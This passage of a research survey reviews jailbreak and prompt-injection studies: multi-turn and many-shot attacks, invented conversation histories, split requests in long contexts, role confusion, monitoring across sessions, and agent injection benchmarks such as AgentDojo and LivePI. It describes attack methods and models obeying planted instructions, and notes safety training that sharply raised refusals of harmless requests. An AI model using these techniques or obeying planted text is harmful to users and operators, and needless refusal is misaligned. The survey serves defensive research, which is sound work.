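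Wei and colleagues measured the horizon for successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B and by TROJail's trained attacker on Llama 3.1 8B. For attacks of three or more turns, the horizon averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 of the attack's length. In a larger run with X-Teaming, it averaged 0.51 of the length across 111 successful five-turn attacks, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-turn attacks recovered their score with the final message alone. Conversations that came close but failed shortened in a similar way.

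In the travel example, the attacker needed five exchanges to find the conversation but only two to repeat it. The removed turns may still have been useful, because the attacker may have used the earlier answers to decide what to ask next. The horizon measures how many exchanges a known attack needs to work again, and discovering the attack can take much more effort. Someone who copies a working conversation can skip most of that search, so defenders can learn little about how hard attacks were to find from a success rate based on replayed conversations.

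The estimates may be somewhat low. A model's replies vary from run to run, and the horizon is defined by the shortest replay that worked, so one lucky reply can shorten it. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay to get more reliable figures. They also note that the horizon depends on the judge, since a lenient judge would accept a shorter replay that recovers only part of the original answer.

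### Rewriting a conversation as a single prompt

If an attack needs several turns, it should fail when all its questions are put into one message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* by applying M2S, a method that turns a conversation into a single prompt, to 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. Its three fixed layouts, one of them a numbered list, kept the attacker's questions in order and left out the model's replies. The average length fell from 2,732 to 1,096 tokens.

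| Model | Original conversation | Three single-prompt layouts | Best of the three for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues report that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. That figure is for GPT-4o and counts the most harmful of three responses to the single prompts in each case, while the conversation had only one try. When the same layout was used throughout, the single prompt did better in six of the 12 comparisons across the four models and worse in the other six. One of its wins was by 0.1 points.

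The judge scored replies from 0 to 1, and Ha and colleagues counted 0.25 or more as a success, a threshold they chose to match human labels. Under a stricter criterion, where only a perfect score counts, the conversations did better than the single prompts in ten of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the conversations reached a perfect score in 31.7% of cases, against 15.6% to 22.9% for the single prompts. The judge read only the final reply of each conversation but the whole response to a single prompt, which may have given the single prompts an advantage.

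So a multi-turn attack can often still work in a single turn, but the answers tend to be less complete. The test also starts from conversations in which people had already made the attack work. Like the replays, it tests whether an attack can be repeated and provides little evidence about whether anyone could have found it without a conversation.

### Internal activity during an attack

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of how a conversation changes the way a model internally processes a harmful request. They studied Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B and on a version with "circuit breakers", extra training that changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that it breaks off its answer. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar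 single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the original.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. The researchers then kept the final, harmful reply from a Crescendo conversation fixed and varied the number of earlier turns before it. As they added turns, the classifiers labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop after the first added turn. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly the same result as using separate turns.

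These measurements fit the idea that a gradual conversation makes a harmful answer look ordinary to the model. They come from only five conversations, which the researchers wrote by hand because they found automated scorers unreliable. The classifiers were also trained on single-turn examples, so they may have responded to some other difference between those examples and a conversation.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a different conclusion after testing three models with three kinds of attack. They measured the models' internal activity at the end of the attacker's message, before the model replied. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the turns went on, especially when the researchers derived the measure from conversations. Removing the earlier turns or merging everything into one message generally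 made them harder to tell apart. The signal for harmfulness was only weakly related to the one that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, so a model may represent a conversation as harmful and still answer.

The two studies measured different things, so both results can hold. A classifier trained on single messages may miss harm in a conversation that a classifier trained on conversations could find. But the studies disagree about whether separate turns matter, since merging them changed little in one study and weakened the signal in the other. Husieva and Alvarez caution that later messages may simply state the harmful aim more openly. Neither study changed a model's internal signals to see whether its answer would change, so neither establishes what causes an attack to succeed.

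### How far the findings agree

The amount of text explains little of the advantage of several turns, at least in conversations of about ten turns. Repeating a request made conversations longer without much gain, single prompts often worked with less than half the tokens, and replays worked with about half the messages. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) divided two harmful tasks into fixed subtasks and gave these to nine models in one message, over several turns, or in separate sessions. Over 1,080 runs, average success was 18.7% with one message, 26% with several turns, and 37.4% with separate sessions, even though the separate sessions gave the model the least text at a time. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the subtasks became more spread out. Success may therefore depend more on how much of the goal is in the model's context at once than on the amount of text. Two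 of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no meaningful increase.

Extra attempts seem to help mainly by letting the attacker find an attack that works. Rewording one blunt request rarely worked, while choosing the best of three layouts raised success on every model in the M2S experiment. Trying different approaches appears to be a better use of attempts than repeating one. The short horizons also fit this explanation, because they imply that some turns in a successful attack served only to find the later ones.

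The evidence on question order is weaker. M2S and the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues both kept the questions in their original sequence, so neither tests the effect of order. The only direct test is the comparison of rising, flat and shuffled questions, which used a single judge and found a clear result for only one of seven models. The replays show that an attack can often succeed without its full build-up. Attacks of three or more turns still needed about half of their messages on average, so a short build-up may be enough. This is consistent with the sharp change that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw after adding a single earlier turn.

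### Four types of attack and what a monitor can see

A monitor that reads one message at a time may detect nothing wrong in any step of a multi-turn attack. Li and colleagues sort attacks into four types by how the attacker organises the harmful aim, and ask how much a monitor would have to read to detect that aim. One attack can belong to several types.

| Type | How it works | What a monitor usually has to see | Controlled experiments in the survey |
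|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Earlier questions prepare the way for a later one | The whole session | Repetition, number of actors and advance drafting |
| Strategy refinement | The attacker follows a plan and may revise it after each reply | The whole session | Order of questions, pace of escalation and three levels of planning |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations explore different paths, and results from one guide the others | All the linked conversations | None |
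| Session splitting | Separate sessions each produce a harmless-looking part, and the attacker combines them | All the linked sessions | None |

Li and colleagues ran three versions of X-Teaming to compare levels of planning. One followed a single plan, one chose among several plans by their scores, and one had a language model choose after reading the conversation so far. Success on GPT-4o rose from 54% to 64% to 82%. Each step changed several parts of the attacker at once, so the experiment doesn't show which changes helped.

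They found no implementations of branching or session splitting that suited a controlled test. Isak and Dressman's experiment partly fills this gap for session splitting, but it covers only two tasks and counts an attack as successful once it earns half the points on a checklist. Branching still lacks a comparable test. Results on retries don't show how well branching works, because this scheme doesn't count several independent attempts as branching.

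Suppose someone asks the travel assistant which businesses surround the main square, then asks in a second session how to recognise a good rail specialist, and in a third which kinds of business on the square sell train tickets. Each conversation is harmless on its own, but together they point to a competitor. To detect this, a monitor would have to link all three sessions to the same person.

Within one session, reading the accumulated conversation helps a monitor modestly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitoring with and without the whole conversation on requests that an attacker has broken into parts. For all nine models tested, having the whole conversation raised the probability that the monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, by 0.033 to 0.089. With Gemma 4, it rose from 0.909 to 0.961. A monitor can still miss an attack when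 it sees all the attacker's questions together. In the M2S experiment, Llama Guard 3 let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the versions that combined the questions into a single prompt. A monitor can also update its assessment after every turn, so it doesn't have to wait for the conversation to end.

Linking sessions made a larger difference in Isak and Dressman's study. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of attacks. Their detector, which keeps a list of what each user has obtained so far, found 75.0%. A simpler method that gathered a user's 20 most suspicious messages found 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions rather than from keeping the list. Experts had to list the components of each attack in advance, and the detectors would miss a user who spread the work over several accounts.

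*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied that case with agents performing cybersecurity tasks. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one context but only 20% of those split across accounts. The paper proposes a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and passes suspicious groups to a language model, which reads the requests together. In simulated traffic, it caught the split attacks about 30% earlier, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and a large service would have a lot of it.

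## Experiments that fill the context with false history or many examples

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get each reply from the model before building on it, but an attacker who can write the context directly can skip that step. In the notation of MT-JailBench, the history H_{t−1} is a list of pairs (q_i, r_i). The model writes every reply r_i in a real conversation, whereas in a false history the attacker writes some or all of them, and the model has no other record to check them against.

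### One invented reply

Suppose the travel agency's website keeps each conversation in the customer's browser and sends all of it to the assistant with every new message. A customer could edit the stored copy so that the assistant appears to have discussed rival agencies and offered to recommend one. The customer's next message would then only need to accept the offer.

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, named this the Context Compliance Attack. They tried it on 11 sensitive tasks, with up to five trials per task for each model. They checked the outputs by hand and counted a task as a success if any trial produced the forbidden content. The attack succeeded on every task with the Llama 3.1 models and on all but one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually on the first trial. It failed on every task with the older Llama 2 models.

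Russinovich and Salem did not report how often the models complied without the invented reply. Some of the tasks are mild, such as a profanity-filled rant about inflation, and a model might have done those anyway. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes closer to measuring what the false history adds, because it kept the content of an attack fixed and changed only its form. On every model tested, the attack worked best as a series of separate invented turns, less well as one long user message, and worst as a direct request. Dividing the conversation into turns therefore seems to make the attack more effective, although Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that merging the turns barely changed a model's internal activity.

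### Where a deployment keeps its history

Many developers' APIs store nothing between requests, which makes the service easier to scale. The caller sends the whole conversation each time, and deployments that pass it straight to the model are exposed to false history. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) lists Copilot and ChatGPT as not susceptible, because their servers keep the conversation. People who run an open-weight model control everything it reads, so they can always invent a history.

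Whatever the developer does, the travel agency can stop customers from rewriting earlier replies by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser. The agency itself, or anyone who stole its access key, could still send the developer's API a false history.

Storing every conversation costs money, so Russinovich and Salem also suggest signatures. The developer uses a secret key to compute a code from the conversation, then checks the code when the caller sends the conversation back. If the caller has changed even one word of an earlier reply, the check fails, and the caller can't produce a new code without the key. An open-weight model would itself have to reject unsigned history, which would require changing how it processes input.

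These measures stop a caller from inventing replies, but they leave two gaps. A caller might send back an older version of the conversation, with its genuine signature, and continue from there, much as automated attackers do when they delete a refusal. A caller can also put anything in the new message, including a made-up transcript. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) tests changes to the history and to the new message separately, in 15-turn sessions. After four ordinary turns, the test program either replaces the stored answer from turn 4 or puts fabricated material in the message at turn 5. The remaining turns show how the conversation develops. A signature would catch the replaced answer but not the fabricated message, because the user really did send it.

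### Hundreds of invented exchanges

Many-shot jailbreaking extends the false history to hundreds of exchanges (a "shot" is an example). It became practical when developers enlarged models' context windows from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in roughly a year. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had a model without safety training write harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, laid them out as a dialogue, added the question they wanted answered, and sent everything as one query. For the travel assistant, the dialogue might contain 200 customers who ask for a competitor and 200 replies that name one.

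The main target was Claude 2.0, a 2023 model. A refusal classifier evaluated the replies. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for four kinds of request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

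A tester who stopped at 16 examples would have thought the attack nearly useless. Examples from several subjects other than that of the final question still worked, though less well for most kinds of request. Examples of discrimination alone, however, failed to produce deceptive content.

### The power law

A success rate near zero says little about how close an attack is to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply, which can rise long before that reply ever appears. With n examples, the average followed a power law:

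−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and approaches zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is the level that remains however many examples the attacker adds. When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Training that raises C moves the line up, and a smaller α makes it flatter.

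This example uses a short forbidden reply, such as the name of a rival agency, with K = 0. The probabilities below are invented to show typical values.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling C makes a single-example attack thousands of times less likely to work, but the attacker can offset this by using four times as many examples. A defence that only raises C will therefore look excellent in a test with short prompts. Halving α doesn't make a single-example attack less likely to work, but it raises the number of examples needed to reach 36.8% from 64 to 4,096. Raising K would help at any prompt length, since K = 1 would keep the typical probability below 36.8%.

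Anil and colleagues found power laws in harmless tasks too, including six sets of trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Models do better at such tasks when the context contains worked examples, which is called in-context learning. If the attack relies on the same ability, removing that ability could make the model worse at following a user's legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the harmful examples, so the attack needed fewer of them.

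Such a curve could arise in a simplified model where one component of the network takes a signal v_i from each example and averages them, h_n = (1/n)·Σ v_i. As the number of examples grows, the variance of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the chance of a harmful reply depends smoothly on h_n, that chance approaches its limit with an error that also shrinks like 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues left open whether real models work this way.

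### Attempts to flatten the curve

Ordinary safety training raised C and left α about the same. Anil and colleagues then trained models to answer safely after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Harmful replies became less likely when the prompt held few examples, but each further example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

Changing the prompt worked better. In a test with 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% when 20 examples of refusals preceded it, and 2% with a written warning before and after it. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested whether the warning would make the model less useful for ordinary requests.

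In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary conversations and on attacks with 8 to 65 examples that ended in a proper reply. After training, adding examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely on three of four test sets. The model almost never produced the harmful reply under the longest attacks tested. It could still learn a simple pattern from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

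The lengths of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues tested with more examples than they had used in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested with at most 48, which was within their training range. On the fourth test set, Ackerman and Panickssery's curve still sloped, and they projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Their experiments stopped at about 8,000 tokens, so it remains unclear whether the flat curves would stay flat up to the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 models can read.

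Ackerman and Panickssery also simulated a host that strips the real role tags from a user's message, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. This weakened the attack but left the slope unchanged on a test set of insults. Anil and colleagues had likewise found that relabelling the speakers in an insults test shifted the curve without flattening it.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a later defence that needs no training. The paper treats the harmful examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning that makes the model drift from its safety training, and counters the drift with one fixed safety example in the context.

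### Results on newer models

The simple form of the attack often fails on recent commercial models, though not always because the model resists it. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 0% success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol for prompts with 256 examples, over 80 HarmBench requests. OpenAI's API filters had blocked the prompts before they reached the model. This is a good result for the deployment, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded.

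Shorter prompts may avoid such filters. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested ten OpenAI models with attacks that use only a few examples. The average success rate per attempt was 14.9% on GPT-4.1 and 1.7% on GPT-5.4, and no attempt succeeded on six of the models, including GPT-5.2. At least one attempt succeeded for all five harmful requests on GPT-4.1 and for three of the five on GPT-5.4. Five requests are too few for a precise estimate.

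### Long contexts without harmful examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that many-shot jailbreaking does not work purely by teaching the model from harmful examples. It tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. When 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples filled the same length, success depended mainly on the length, not on the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, even meaningless placeholder text did as well as harmful examples or better.

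Success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as the power law would suggest. But the main experiments also opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Because the secret-role instruction was itself a jailbreak, the results don't show that long text alone makes a model unsafe. They do suggest that learning from harmful examples doesn't fully explain the attacks' success, at least for these open models. In ordinary conversations of about ten turns, by contrast, the amount of text seemed to matter little.

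A long document can also hide what the user wants. Suppose a customer uploads a travel diary to the agency's assistant. The diary contains a request for an unspecified recommendation in one line and a mention of rival agencies in another, many pages later. The customer asks the assistant to carry out the request in the diary. To apply its rule, the assistant has to connect the two lines and recognise that the combined request is forbidden.

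In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 15 models. They took 100 harmful requests and either left each one whole or split it into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the full aim. They presented the text alone or inserted it at random points in a book, for a total of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, and always ended with the same neutral question. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not fulfil the harmful request, with the three kinds of splitting averaged for each model.

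| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Split request, no filler | Split request, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 16 |
| Average of all 15 models | 95 | 55 | 42 |

Splitting the request lowered safety more than adding filler did. On average, splitting alone cut the safe share from 100% to 55%. When Fu and colleagues also added 64,000 tokens of filler, the share fell another 13 points, and nearly all of that further drop had already occurred at 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next, however, did better with the filler than without it.

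A model could also score as safe because it failed to find the fragments. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless requests split in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b recovered 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, so it could evidently reassemble the fragments, yet it avoided fulfilling only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which might help them notice that a request is harmful. With 64,000 tokens of context, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With more reasoning, the smaller GPT-oss-20b also showed fewer cases in its written reasoning where it assembled the request without recognising the harm. However, more than a third of harmful requests still succeeded against the larger model at high effort, and the extra reasoning takes time and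 computation.

One safety training method made for reasoning models raised a small model's share of safe responses to split requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2%. Being able to reason over a long context therefore doesn't keep a model safe by itself, and some safety training makes the model much less useful.

### Judging the speaker by style

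False histories raise the question of how a model decides who wrote a piece of text. In their role-confusion account, Ye and colleagues argue that models judge this partly by how the text sounds. They applied their classifiers to 200 real conversations on four open models. When they put users' messages inside the tag for tool results, the classifiers still rated the text 76% to 88% likely, on average, to be user text, and never more than 20% likely to be a tool result.

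They then tested whether this affects behaviour, using text that resembled a model's reasoning but arrived in the user's message. On six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, such text raised the success rate of harmful requests from at most 4% to an average of about 60%. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the models apparently weren't persuaded by what the text said.

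The internal measurements also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by how strongly the model internally represented the attacker's text as its own reasoning. Success was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. In another 1,000 attempts, an instruction planted in a web page told an agent to send out a file. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the model represented the instruction more strongly as user text. The 626 attempts included the rewritten versions, so the first trend partly repeats the finding about style. Rewriting might also have changed something besides style that affects the model.

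Anil and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2024. They replaced the labels for user and assistant with unrelated words, and within a few exchanges the model's internal activity at those words came to resemble its activity at the real labels. This may be why removing the labels from a many-shot prompt weakens the attack but doesn't always stop it from becoming more effective as examples are added.

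Ye and colleagues probably go too far in arguing that, to a model, sounding like a role is the same as having it. In *ContextualJailbreak*, the same words succeeded more often as separate turns than inside one user message, so the formal structure still has some effect. The internal measurements also come only from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the roles better.

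Ye and colleagues found that position matters as well as style. Text registered less as part of the system prompt the later it came, and adding system tags further down made no difference. If this holds for the travel assistant, its rule about competitors may have less effect at the end of a long system prompt than at the beginning.

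## Simulated agents that read planted instructions

The attackers in the last section sent their text directly to the model. A stranger who emails the travel agency has to wait for the assistant to open the message, which it may never do. To test this kind of attack, researchers need an agent with tools, a task that leads it to the planted text, and a harmful action it could then take. They mostly simulate the inbox, the bookings and the tools to avoid affecting real bookings.

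### The parts of an injection test

*AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated attacker for such tests. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's message, but it can plant text in one item of data that the agent retrieves. A test case usually pairs a user task with an injection task, which consists of the attacker's goal and a rule for deciding whether the agent achieved it.

Suppose the travel agency is thinking of letting its assistant change bookings. A tester builds a copy of the assistant with a simulated booking tool and sets up this case:

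| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A standard room for Friday in the booking list, and an email from the hotel in the inbox |
| User task | Find out whether the hotel has confirmed a late arrival |
| Planted text | A line in the hotel's email that asks for a change to the most expensive suite |
| Usefulness check | The reply says the hotel will hold the room until midnight, and the booking is unchanged |
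| Security check | The booking list now shows the suite |

The tester first runs the case with an ordinary email, to see whether the assistant can answer the question. In a second run, the customer openly asks for the suite. If the assistant can't make the change even then, perhaps because the tool needs a payment card, its failure to obey the planted line wouldn't be evidence that it is secure. The third run contains the planted line. A program then compares the booking list before and after, so no one has to interpret the assistant's reply to tell whether the attack worked.

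With ten customer requests and four attacker goals, the tester has 40 pairs. Say the assistant handles nine of the ten requests when there is no attack. Under attack, it answers correctly and leaves the booking alone in 26 pairs, answers correctly but also does what the attacker wanted in six, does only what the attacker wanted in two, and does neither in six. These results give three scores, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined as follows:

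- benign utility is the share of user tasks solved without an attack, here 90%;
- utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects, here 26/40, or 65%;
- the targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met, here 8/40, or 20%.

Attack success rates have to be reported alongside scores for completing the user's requests, because an assistant that never opened an email would have an attack success rate of zero and be nearly useless. In six pairs, the assistant completed neither the user's request nor the planted instruction. The planted text may have confused it, but the request it couldn't handle even without an attack could explain up to four of these failures.

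### From demonstrations to benchmarks

After the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *InjecAgent*, the first benchmark for indirect injection against agents with tools. They went through 330 tools and found 17 that return text an outsider could plausibly write, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. They wrote one user request for each of the 17 tools and a set of 62 attacker instructions, each calling for a different tool, then paired every request with every instruction to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks about a dentist's reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction for the agent to book an appointment.

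GPT-4 drafted the cases, and about 30% of its attacker instructions lacked a detail that the harmful tool required. The researchers filled in these details because an agent that stopped to ask which currency to use, for example, would otherwise appear to have resisted the attack. They excluded garbled outputs from the success rate for the same reason. GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of valid cases when prompted to alternate between reasoning and tool calls (the ReAct format). Adding a fixed phrase that told the agent to ignore earlier instructions raised this to 47%. The same phrase lowered the rate for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, so a phrase that strengthens an attack on one model can help another model detect it.

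InjecAgent starts each case just after the agent has called the right tool and received the planted text. AgentDojo, which followed a few months later, lets the agent plan and carry out the whole task, with up to 18 tool calls, in a simulated office, chat service, bank or travel agency. It pairs 97 user tasks with the attacker goals in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. In the travel agency, for example, one user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and one attacker wants a reservation at the most expensive hotel in Paris. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs to check the state of the environment because a model acting as judge would also read the planted text, and a successful attack might hijack the judge too.

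The best agents of 2024 solved less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, and attacks against them succeeded in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a weak model may try to follow the attacker's instruction and fail. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, which is another reason to report usefulness alongside it. Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing someone a security code.

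AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and it includes the check, used above, that the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when the user asks for it. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that others could add attacks. Most published success rates still come from fixed sets of attack texts, as *AutoPI* notes, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly overturned such results. Based on its own experiments on agent hijacking, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST also recommends adaptive tests and continual additions to shared benchmarks.

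Several benchmarks from 2026 examine more closely where an outsider could put text. *MetaPI* (2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. One of these benchmarks simulates nine consumer apps, and much of what the agent reads in them looks external but comes from the service itself or from the user. A test that plants text in those places gives the attacker access that no real outsider has. In the travel agency's inbox, a stranger controls the body of an email but not the time the agency's server received it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, distinguishes 12 ways the agent reads from its surroundings. It can put the planted text before, after or inside the original content, or replace that content.

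*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers subtler attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, planted text might lead the travel assistant to give the wrong hour when asked about late arrival. The booking list would look fine, so a check written for the suite would miss the harm.

### How late the instruction appears

An agent can avoid an attack by finishing its task before it reaches the planted text, which has little to do with its judgement. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, separated these cases from those in which the agent read the text and resisted it. Rashidi used 20 scenarios, each solvable with a sequence of three tools, and planted an instruction in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. The last column is calculated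 from the others.

| Tool with the planted text | Not reached | Reached but not obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed, as share of runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Across all 20 runs, success falls from 60% at the first position to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% at the next four. Most of the first drop disappears when runs that never reached the text are excluded. It is hard to tell whether the instruction also becomes less effective later in a task, because only seven runs reached the text at the second position and seven at the third. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the tool at that position first, so the text didn't really arrive late. The fourth and fifth positions lie outside the normal course of every task, so their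 zeros provide almost no evidence about longer tasks.

Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool's output would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That holds for attackers who spread their text evenly over the five positions, but an attacker who knew of the defence would avoid the first position. In the file scenarios, the agent usually needed the second tool to open the document before it could finish, and three of four attacks at the second position worked.

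Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the planted instructions at any position. At the first position, it answered nine of the 20 requests without calling a tool, so it never saw the planted text in those runs, and it resisted in the other 11. Zero successes in 20 runs per position is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. Rashidi also varied the wording. On GPT-4o mini, success rates ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for text that assigned the agent a new role, but with so few runs, none of the comparisons between wordings was statistically significant.

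The same effect appears in a larger test of shopping agents by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?* When an agent had to complete the whole task from the shop's home page, an attack that induced a purchase succeeded 70.8% of the time. When the agent started directly at the planted text, the rate was 97.2%. Inspection of the runs suggested that the difference came from agents that failed on the way. Success can be written as

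P(success) = P(the agent reaches the text) × P(the agent obeys | it reaches the text)

A more capable agent may raise the first factor, and with it the success rate, without becoming any more gullible.

Some testers make sure the agent always reaches the planted text, so that every run measures whether it obeys. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent runs and replayed each on the target model from the point where an outsider could have planted text. The report advises caution in comparing models, because the target can behave oddly when it continues another agent's run and because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models.

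### The channel it arrives by

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compared input channels on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can read messages, run programs and manage files on its user's machine. The test was only partly simulated. The agent ran on a real server, with real email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance, all under the researchers' control. The benchmark covers seven input channels: WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, email, local documents, links to code repositories, and Gists, which are short texts published on GitHub. It combines these with 12 attack techniques and five goals, giving 169 feasible cases.

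An attack counts as successful only if the planted content affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was met. GPT-5.3 judged the runs, and the researchers also inspected sent mail, transaction records and other traces. The table gives the percentage of cases that succeeded, with the three chat surfaces combined.

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
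|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local documents | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Repository links | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gists | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result to how OpenClaw assembles the context. It labels messages from anyone in the group as user messages, while tool results get a label of their own. Replacing the model would not fix this, because the software assigns the wrong role before the model reads the message. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the models themselves confused the roles.

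The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Weighting the five rows equally would raise its rate from 10.7% to 30.4%. Operators would learn more from the rows for the channels they use than from the total. The travel agency, which has no group chat, could ignore the group chat row, which is the worst.

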